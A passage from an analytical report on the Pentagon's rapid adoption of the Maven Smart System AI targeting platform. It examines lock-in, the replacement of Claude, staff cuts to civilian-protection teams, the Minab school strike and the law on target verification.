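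In his most far-reaching instruction, Hegseth tells staff to work out how they would have designed each process if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way. This is sensible for the 72-hour air tasking cycle, which owes much of its length to older tools. But a slow step can be useful in ways that nobody wrote down. For example, the 12 hours between finished orders and the flying day also give an analyst time to call and raise a doubt. Someone redesigning the cycle around software might see those hours only as delay. Switching off the software after such a redesign would not restore the old process.

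Some of this rebuilding has already happened. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September that operators take the existing process and "reconstruct it" around the new tools, and he called the result "magic on the battlefield" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The pressure also reaches ordinary offices. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official who had told staff not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn. The rule concerned a general office chatbot, not targeting, but it shows how quickly a manager can make an optional tool mandatory.

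### A permanent place in the budget

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of the US fiscal year in September. That status would give it a dedicated budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the status "as permanent a position as a program can get" in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services and their allies.

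Feinberg's order followed two years of rapid growth. The table combines figures from DefenseScoop, Harper and CSIS. CSIS also describes the 2027 budget request.

| Date | Money | People using the platform |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Contract worth up to $480 million over five years | Initially for five combatant commands |
| May 2025 | Limit raised to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | More than 20,000 |
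| January 2026 | No new figure | About 50,000 |
| September 2026 | No new figure | More than 100,000 |
| Fiscal year 2027 | $2.3 billion requested, shared with the Joint Fires Network | No figure |

The $2.3 billion also covers a second battle-management platform and needs congressional approval, so comparing it with the contract limits doesn't show how much Maven's own budget has grown.

The war with Iran probably explains only part of the latest rise in Maven users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, links the rise to the war, but the number of users grew about two and a half times in the eight months before January 2026 and roughly doubled in the eight months after it, so Maven was already spreading at least as fast before the war. By March every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).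 User numbers do not measure how many people rely on the platform every day or how many use it for targeting.

The Marine Corps has gone furthest in making access routine. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that authorised personnel at every level of the covered commands have been able to get their own accounts since 1 October 2026. Each command must also name someone to lead the rollout, which gives Maven an advocate there that the older methods don't obviously have.

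Those methods depended on systems that Maven has partly displaced. In March Stanley said that decision-makers used to look at eight or nine of them. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September he was saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten". Whether a headquarters could open the old systems again depends on what "replaced" means. It could if they still run in the background and feed data into Maven, but not if the Pentagon has shut them down. Stanley's description in March of combining many feeds in one display suggests that at least some of them still run.

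Maven is also spreading beyond targeting into logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). These uses may be harmless, and better ammunition records would be useful. But a supply officer who tracks missiles on Maven would object to losing it even if its target recommendations were poor, so replacing it would mean persuading many people whose work has nothing to do with targeting.

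A former senior defence official drew a similar distinction to DefenseScoop between platforms that show commanders what is happening and platforms that let them run operations, including targeting. If Palantir made Maven the main platform of the second kind, the official said, "that would lock them in for a decade." The official still favoured Feinberg's proposals, because a single manager would create accountability that had been missing.

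It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Feinberg had set almost two dozen tasks, including moving Maven's administration to another agency and transferring its contracts to an existing Army agreement. He also allowed officials to change the timetable if a task would disrupt the service to troops, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. Harper described Feinberg's order a week before the deadline, and Vincent (2026) described it two months after the deadline in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, but neither reported that the change was complete.

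By then Stanley's office had become the Super Intelligence Office, and its website no longer listed most of its leaders. The Pentagon declined to confirm who was running the Maven programme. An anonymous source said the director whose appointment had been reported in August had already left. Feinberg had promised that programme status would bring rigorous testing and "clear lines of accountability". A separate budget line would at least make it easier for Congress to ask what the programme's money was spent on.

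### Training people for one process

Programme status also affects what officers learn. Emelia Probasco, whose study described the 18th Airborne Corps' trials, told DefenseScoop that the real purpose of making Maven a programme of record was to tell the armed services to start taking care of training and maintenance. Until then, Maven had no formal training scheme. The Pentagon's standard checklist for a new capability covers doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy. Probasco said the services do not really start on it until a system becomes a programme of record.

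Formal training could improve review, because an officer who learns where the image models fail is more likely to catch a mistake than one who picks up the platform from a colleague. Probasco thinks Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure. She worries that programme status could "squash the innovation" that made it popular, which would be almost the opposite of lock-in.

Staff can lose the older skills without anyone deciding to abandon them. Suppose a third of a 20-person targeting staff moves to new posts each year, and every replacement has worked only with Maven. After three years, about six people would remain who had run the process without it. Those six could not do the old job alone if it had relied on hundreds of supporting analysts whose posts no longer existed. Separate cuts to civilian-protection staff would make the slower checks even harder to restore.

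Outsiders can't easily tell how far this has gone in US headquarters. The Joint Targeting School still teaches the six phases, so students learn what the steps are for even if they later carry them out on a screen. But the ten-day classroom course doesn't give them the experience of running the process during a war.

### Allies on the same network

Allies can make a process harder to abandon because they need to exchange targets. In March 2025, NATO bought its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations. NATO's procurement agency said the purchase was one of the fastest in the alliance's history, taking six months from setting out the requirement. CSIS also lists NATO allies among the platform's users.

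The British Army's Asgard project links sensors, software and weapons to find and strike targets faster. Soldiers tried it in Estonia in May 2025. The following month, the government's Strategic Defence Review set 2027 as the date for a wider "digital targeting web", backed by more than £1 billion, that would connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces. A drone from one service could then find a target for another service's ship or aircraft to strike.

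If a British unit finds a target and the nearest aircraft that can hit it is American, a shared system saves both sides from copying coordinates by hand. A country that left the network would have to go back to copying them, and risk mistakes, or wait while others struck. A country that stayed might come under pressure to match its partners' pace, because a British lawyer who needs an hour would hold up American aircraft as well as British ones.

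Allies can connect their equipment without depending on a single company, though. They can agree on a common format for target data and still run different software and different reviews. C4ISRNet, a defence news site, reported in September 2026 that the French firm Thales was in "quite advanced" talks with several NATO countries about its own AI-powered command software. If those talks succeed, some allies may have a practical alternative to Palantir.

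### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, is a partial test of how hard it is to remove AI from targeting software. Claude was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks and initially powered Maven's language tools. When the two sides renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

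Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance on that scale would violate fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use software it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier's restrictions could make a model fail during an operation. The January strategy had already required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI services contract within 180 days, so the dispute affected other suppliers too.

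In late February 2026 Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a term the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. The timing was awkward because US forces were reportedly using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in the spring that the department had been "single-threaded" on one supplier and that he could not simply turn on another model, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work.

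Even so, the Pentagon moved off Claude within months. On 10 September Michael told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago", as had about 90 per cent of the classified work overall. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was built into several systems, according to a BBC report relayed by the South Korean outlet iNews24. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) ("The Pentagon stops using Anthropic's AI tools"), which also draws on the BBC, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October.

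Other suppliers were eager to step in. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals and commanders were already calling small AI companies in April. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal at the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had reason to present the change as a success, and he gave no figures on accuracy.

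The change shows that the Pentagon can replace a model, even one its staff relied on during a war. It is much weaker evidence that the Pentagon could abandon the software-driven process, because Maven kept its map, workflow, users and main contractor while a different model searched the reports and wrote the summaries. Palantir says its software can work with many models, so it had prepared for this kind of replacement. Removing Palantir would be harder, and going back to a slower process with a larger staff would be harder still.

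Anthropic's limits covered weapons that attack without human intervention, but not software that, like Maven, proposes targets for people to approve. Removing the company therefore took away a possible obstacle to future autonomous weapons but did little to change how officers were choosing targets at the time.

A new model can also create work for reviewers, because even if its summaries are better overall, they may leave out different details than the old model's did. An officer who had learned which of Claude's summaries to distrust would have to learn this again for the new model. Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time to learn one model's weaknesses before the next arrived.

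The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called one of two designations "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The judge also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. The majority found it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

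On 20 October, 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They argued that the label was a pretext, pointing out that the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before preparing any formal justification. They also warned that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two sides were still at an impasse then. A supplier watching the case could reasonably conclude that if it insists on limits, it might lose billions of dollars in business, as Anthropic says it has.

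### What still slows adoption

Judging by the Pentagon's own orders, its software seems less firmly established than the user numbers suggest. In January 2026 Hegseth had to order the armed services to hand over lists of their data within 30 days, although a May 2021 memo had already required them to keep such lists. He would not need his seven-day rule on refused requests if units shared their data freely. A platform cannot combine records without access to them, and a unit that keeps its data separate can keep working in its old way.

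Computing power is also short. Mazol told the September conference that the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres and needs secure ones of its own. One official complained to Vincent that they could not build agents on the general AI portal or connect its tools to an inbox. Work that took the official four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account.

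In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and did not track progress towards specific goals. CSIS's summary of the audit adds that the services were duplicating one another's work, that rules limited data sharing and that lessons from experiments were not reaching everyone who needed them. Some of this may have changed since then, as Feinberg's order almost a year later called for a plan to speed up and reorganise the work.

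Weak coordination makes it harder to impose one process on everyone, but also harder to stop a bad one. Without specific goals, officials cannot easily tell when a system has failed. If headquarters do not share what they learn from experiments, one may discover a serious fault while others keep using the same tool.

Adoption has also depended on deliberate choices. Hegseth ordered the measurements, Feinberg ordered the budget line, and the Marine Corps opened up its accounts. Their successors could reverse each of these decisions, and Congress could refuse the money. Even large military programmes can end this way. In 2009, after spending billions of dollars, the US Army cancelled much of Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked vehicles and sensors.

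Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven was also growing "because people like it". Few analysts would want to return to copying coordinates between eight screens, but a headquarters could restore a slower review without making them do so. It could keep the shared map and the digital orders while giving a lawyer or a second analyst more time before each strike.

The January memo orders programme managers to buy AI systems in replaceable parts, with enough documentation for another company to connect its own software without the main contractor's help. If managers enforce this, the Pentagon could replace Palantir's platform piece by piece. The Marine Corps says the Pentagon owns Maven's data and interfaces, which should also help. But replaceable parts mainly reduce the Pentagon's dependence on its suppliers. To bring back a longer review, a commander would still need enough trained reviewers,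 and superiors willing to accept a longer cycle time in the monthly report.

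## The slower checks and the Minab school strike

A headquarters that wants to be surer of a target can ask for a new photograph or a review by a second analyst, a specialist in civilian harm or a lawyer. Each check takes time and catches different mistakes.

A new photograph can show that a building has changed, but someone has to send a drone or wait for a satellite and a clear sky, then compare the picture with older ones. A walled building beside a naval base may look like part of the base in a single photograph, while comparing photographs taken a few years apart can show that the wall is new and separates the building from the base.

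A second analyst is most useful when working from the original evidence. An analyst who only reads a colleague's folder can check whether it makes sense, but will probably accept the facts in it. Some headquarters also use a "red team", a group whose job is to argue against the plan. Under a 2022 Pentagon plan, red teams were to help prevent mistaken identification, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog.

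Civilian-harm specialists work out how people live around the targets. A military lawyer considers whether the evidence is good enough and whether the expected harm is acceptable. Legal review is a weak safeguard against old data, though, because a careful lawyer may approve a strike on a school if the folder still describes the building as a naval facility.

### Fewer people to do the checking

After years of heavy civilian losses in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon set up the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2022. It placed specialists in the regional commands, where they sometimes acted as red teams, and in 2023 it opened the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research. Most of these staff had left or moved to other jobs by the time the United States attacked Iran. The table combines figures from ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to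 keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) and The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

| Staff | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 16 or 10 | 1 |

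ProPublica puts Central Command's full team at 16 people. Admiral Cooper, who heads the command, agreed at a Senate hearing that the team had shrunk from ten to one. The starting figures may differ because some of the 16 posts were empty.

Early in 2025 Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut the programme's staff by 65 per cent, keep only a small office in Washington or abolish it. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut and two refused all three options. Central Command wanted to keep its whole team and said it needed at least nine people to function. It warned in a memo that losing them would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth cut more deeply than any commander had wanted. All of the military's civilian-protection work had cost an estimated $80 million a year.

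The Army's civilian leaders had called the programme redundant, and it had weaknesses before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Commands struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to assign responsibility for each task.

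Hegseth had not announced a decision on the programme's future by April 2026, but many offices had stopped work on it long before. The Army ended funding for red-team instructors and for a civilian-harm database that was due to open in October 2025. An official at one command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The programme lost staff even though the law still required the Pentagon to have a civilian-casualty policy and run the center, and the Joint Staff had written lessons about civilian harm into its targeting manual in September 2024.

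Cooper defended the cuts at the hearing, according to a transcript from Senator Mark Kelly's office (*In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). He said the nine people had moved to other jobs in the command, that protecting civilians had become part of its culture, and that "dozens, if not hundreds" of people took part. When Kelly asked what the nine had done, Cooper did not describe their work. Involving more people could be better than leaving civilian protection to a small specialist office, but an officer who also has to find targets and assign missiles has less time to look for schools.

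It is harder to say how many military lawyers Hegseth has cut. He dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. We Got This Covered's *What do you know, it was Hegseth’s fears of wokeness* reports that he announced further cuts in March 2026, but the article, from an entertainment site, gives no figure. It is also unclear how many of the affected lawyers advised on targets.

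### The first day of the war with Iran

American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9:45 a.m. local time on 28 February 2026, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). Over the next 24 hours, the United States reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets, an average of about 42 an hour.

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in the campaign. "Supported" could mean that the software found a target, or only that someone used it to send the order.

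Reports disagree more sharply about the language model Claude. The Decoder says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets. The number of targets suggested is also suspiciously close to the number struck, which would leave almost no room for rejected suggestions or for targets that staff had prepared without Claude. One figure may be a garbled version of the other.

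The United States and its ally chose when the war would begin, so staff could check the first day's targets in advance. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours. Seven people working 40 hours a week could finish in two weeks, but a single specialist would need nearly three months.

### How a school stayed on the target list

Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood in the town of Minab, in southern Iran, less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the school from the base appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

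The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026. It relies on what Pentagon officials said about an internal review that the Pentagon has not released, so outsiders cannot check their account against the review. Kalinin (2026) summarises the investigation in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology"), an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus.

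For years, US military intelligence classed the school's grounds as a Revolutionary Guard site. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database. Planners took their targets from the main database, and nobody corrected the entry there. The analyst's slow check, made more than six years before the strike, therefore did not prevent it.

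Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to pick out old or contradictory intelligence by itself. The command's civilian-harm team, by then down to one person, did not check the site before the strike.

CNN's sources describe a more deliberate failure. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that senior commanders, for "expediency", ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran. Officials told CNN that this led directly to the attack on the school.

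The provincial governor said the missiles hit at about 10:45 a.m., an hour into the war. A resident told Amnesty that at around 10 a.m. school staff had begun asking parents to collect their children. Some parents were among the dead. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded.

Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided weapons had hit the school. According to Bloomberg's investigation, they were two American Tomahawk cruise missiles. The weapons were precise in the narrow sense that they landed where their crews had aimed them.

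The table sets out the reported failures and what might have interrupted each one.

| Reported failure | What might have caught it |
|---|---|
| The main database still classed the school as a military site | Comparing recent satellite images with old ones |
| The 2019 note stayed in a separate system | A link between the systems, or a person responsible for passing on changes |
| Commanders went ahead despite warnings about old intelligence | A rule that nobody may strike a target until someone has updated its entry |
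| No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site | A larger team that saw the target list before the war |
| Some staff expected Maven to notice old data | Training on what the software did and did not check |

The safeguards at Minab were much weaker than independent checks would have been, because several of them depended on the same database entry. A planner, a lawyer and a commander could each find that the target matched that entry. If five checks were independent and each missed one mistake in five, together they would miss only about one in 3,000.

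### Bad data, missing staff, trust in software or haste

The most common explanation is bad data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes this case, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Investigators saw the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.

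The wrong database entry explains why the school was on the target list, and without it there would have been no reason to aim at the school. It doesn't explain why nobody took the school off the list in ten years. Every large database contains errors, and armed forces check targets partly to find them. Semafor itself notes that there was plenty of public information about the school and that satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new images.

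Some Democratic senators and humanitarian groups asked whether the staff cuts had contributed. It is plausible that they did, since Central Command had predicted more misidentification and then misidentified a school. A team of 16 spending half an hour on each target could have checked 1,000 targets in about four working days. But nobody has shown that a full team would have received the list or spotted the wall, and the wrong entry had gone uncorrected when the team was at its largest. Current and former members of the programme told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran and Yemen.

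The evidence about trust in software comes from Bloomberg's sources, who said that only some staff expected Maven to find outdated intelligence. If so, those staff showed a form of automation bias by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

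Palantir may be right about its responsibilities, but the staff may still have relied on a check that did not exist. A platform that shows many sources on one map can easily give the impression that they have been compared. Central Command also has nobody checking for old data if Palantir does not do it and users think the software does.

It is unclear whether Maven recommended the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not independently select targets. Both could be true if the software took the site from the database and ranked it highly, and a person then approved it. David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said in October that, in his opinion, a human had made the final decision.

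CNN's account suggests that commanders acted in haste. It also affects how to interpret the other explanations, because commanders who had received warnings knew that some of their data were old. They would then have rushed before the war, when they had time to check, rather than because a launcher was about to fire. This is perhaps the clearest sign in the Minab case that pressure for speed overrode a slower check. But the account relies on anonymous officials, and the reported warnings were about potential targets in general. There is no public evidence that anyone warned a commander about this school.

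### What investigators have and have not said

The Pentagon has never formally accepted responsibility for the strike. Hegseth said that the United States does not target civilians and would investigate. In May, Cooper told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose and that "mistakes are made".

The military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the site of the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Staff completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, according to CNN. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, normally study all the intelligence about a notable strike. As of early July, nobody had ordered this third stage.

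CNN's sources disagree about the reason. One said the agency's review could not run alongside an independent investigation by a general from outside Central Command. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the agency's assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The general's findings reached Central Command in April 2026, but it wanted to look further into mistakes going back years. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

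Secrecy can also make the next mistake more likely. CNN's sources said Central Command had restricted access to interviews with people involved in the strike to a few officers, even though commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used them. If another headquarters was working from a similarly outdated entry, it had no easy way to learn of the problem.

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had failed to "do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It concluded that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity.

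"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction. The mission also had no American evidence, because its investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no answer, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The mission's criticism of the checking does not depend on Maven's exact role, because anyone could have found the wall and the public signs of a school.

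### Minab and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The same kind of error can happen without AI, as it did when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In both cases, someone in the US government had the right information, but the database that reviewers relied on did not include it.

The mistakes were slightly different. In 1999 the CIA chose a real Yugoslav supply directorate but got its location wrong, and a better map would have saved the embassy. At Minab, planners had the right location but were wrong about what was there. To avoid that mistake, someone would have had to notice that the site had changed over time.

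Comparing thousands of places over time is tedious for people and fairly easy for software. By 2026 the US military had a platform that could combine satellite images, public information and intelligence records, so the military had a much better chance of catching the error than the analysts of 1999 did. This counts against the idea that AI caused the Minab strike, and also against the idea that buying AI is enough to prevent such a strike.

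The number of targets is another difference. Suppose one approved target in 1,000 is really a school, an embassy or something else that nobody meant to hit. A force that strikes 50 targets a day would make this mistake about once every three weeks, and one that strikes 1,000 a day would make it about once a day.

The bombing of Iraq in 2003 reached a high rate of strikes without AI. The United States might have struck 1,000 prepared targets on the first day of the Iran war without Maven if enough people had worked on the list for long enough. A larger staff might still have missed the error, as Belgrade shows, but more people would have had a chance to recognise the school.

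The government also explained itself faster in 1999. CIA director George Tenet publicly described the chain of errors to a congressional committee within 11 weeks of the bombing. Nine months after the Minab strike, the public still depends on leaks for an explanation.

### More AI to check the intelligence

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anything unusual or inconsistent, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

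These changes address the actual mistake. A program that compared old and new pictures of the school, or found public references to it, would have had a good chance of raising an alarm. Refreshing the planned targets would have given an analyst a reason to recheck them.

Civilian-protection staff have built AI tools too. The center's remaining employees used Maven to develop a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of the civilians around them. One defence official told The Intercept that it offered a "better layer of protection". In an Army exercise, an AI assistant loaded with civilian-harm data cut the time needed to produce assessments by 97 per cent, so one that used to take ten hours would take 18 minutes. That could let a small team cover many more sites, although the center's report, as The Intercept describes it, gives no figure for the accuracy of the faster assessments.

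A hypothetical list of 2,000 planned targets shows both the benefit and the danger. Suppose 20 of the sites have become schools, clinics or homes since anyone last looked. Checking every site for half an hour would take 1,000 hours. If the new software flags 18 of the 20, along with 100 sites where nothing is wrong, people can check all the flagged sites in 59 hours and will probably save 18 places that they might never have reached without the software.

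The other two carry no warning, and staff have less reason to doubt them than before. Before Minab, the people who expected Maven to flag old data were apparently wrong. With the upgrade, they are right most of the time, so more of their colleagues may start to expect this too. If a commander then keeps only enough reviewers for the 59 hours, nobody will be available to look at anything else. The headquarters would then depend more on the software, even though the software had made this list safer.

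Staff could limit that dependence by also checking a random sample of unflagged sites. Checking 200 would take another 100 hours and would probably find neither of the two schools or clinics, but repeating the check for every new list would show how often the software misses something. It would also give analysts regular practice at judging sites without a prompt from the software.

The Pentagon may restore some of the people who could do this. In April 2026 its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the civilian-protection programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of its former strength. The commanders supported the idea, and ProPublica reported in August that a partial revival could come soon. In September, however, the United States did not attend a NATO meeting of a civilian-protection group it had helped to found, according to *US absent as western powers meet on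 wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

Commanders also have to act on a warning from Maven for it to prevent a mistaken strike. If CNN's account is right, they already had warnings about old intelligence and went ahead anyway. An automatic flag is easier to record than a colleague's doubts, and an investigator could later see who had dismissed it. But a commander in a hurry can still go ahead unless an unresolved flag blocks the strike.

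Maven also cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases. If it flags a school that a database lists as a naval facility, a person has to get the entry changed. Otherwise the correction stays in one system and the mistake in another, as happened with the analyst's note in 2019.

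## What law and policy require, and ways to keep deliberation

The legal duty to verify targets is much older than the software used to find them. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but according to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), the duty is probably also customary law, which would bind them anyway.

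Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack fighters and military objectives, such as a rocket store, but not civilians or civilian objects, such as a flour store. The proportionality rule forbids an attack on the rocket store if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if they learn that they were wrong about the target.

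A commander has to verify a target before weighing the benefit of striking it against the danger to civilians. A commander who does not know whether the warehouse still holds rockets cannot say what destroying it would achieve, and so can only guess how that benefit compares with the danger to the clinic.

### What "feasible" means when software is fast

The treaty does not define "feasible". When Britain ratified it, the government said it understood the word to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A crew watching a launcher prepare to fire therefore has to check much less than planners who choose when a war starts.

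Commanders must decide in good faith on the information available at the time, even under time pressure, as Watson (2026) notes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*. This rule protects the crew from being judged in hindsight, but it is less clear that it protects a headquarters that created the time pressure. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherently scarce time, as when a nuclear missile will land within 30 minutes, from time that commanders make scarce by pressing their staff to keep up with a machine. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the shortage as an excuse.

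Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have done. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) worry that this standard could weaken, because if most commanders approve strikes at high speed, a hurried check may start to look reasonable. They give no example of a court accepting a lower standard. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that the pace of the US war with Iran, about 340 targets a day over the first 38 days, could overwhelm the capacity to verify targets.

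Faster tools can also make more checking feasible. Supporters of military AI say it could reduce human error and limit civilian harm. Assaad and Dorsey treat that claim with caution in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025). The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) summarises Megan Ezekannagha's argument that AI can help the Army return fire faster within existing law, and that proper use of it can improve target validation. If a program can compare old and new photographs of 1,000 sites overnight, a commander can hardly claim that the comparison was impractical, so a military that buys the program would have a greater legal duty to check.

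Human Rights Watch's position seems more convincing for a planned campaign, because the attacker chooses both the date and the number of targets. It is harder to apply when an enemy's speed forces quick decisions, as in an artillery duel.

Precautions also start long before anyone reviews a name or a building. Wolf divides the process into stages, using press reports about Lavender as an illustration without assuming they are accurate. First, someone decides which groups of people are lawful targets, how to sort individuals into those groups and which features to sort them by. The software then classifies a particular person, and after that staff find and identify the person.

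Each stage offers a chance to prevent mistakes. Lawyers can decide months ahead whether civil defence workers count as fighters, and data scientists can test in advance whether changing phones often is a good sign of membership. Wolf concludes that human oversight remains essential, but that precautions outside the reviewer's control are possible and sometimes legally necessary. A force therefore cannot show that it did everything feasible just by saying the reviewer had no time.

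### Whether software turns proportionality into arithmetic

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that decision-support software can be harmful even when a person makes the final choice. Drawing on reports about Israel's systems, they argue that the software's speed, its errors and its users' biases can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally important decisions.

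Jessica Dorsey develops the argument about numbers in a separate paper, *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025). Proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, but the two have no common unit, and the law gives no figure for "excessive" harm. Armed forces have nevertheless used figures such as the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", which lets an officer approve a strike without asking a superior if expected civilian deaths are below it. Dorsey fears that software will produce estimates of civilian deaths in bulk and present them as optimised answers, leading commanders to stop judging proportionality themselves.

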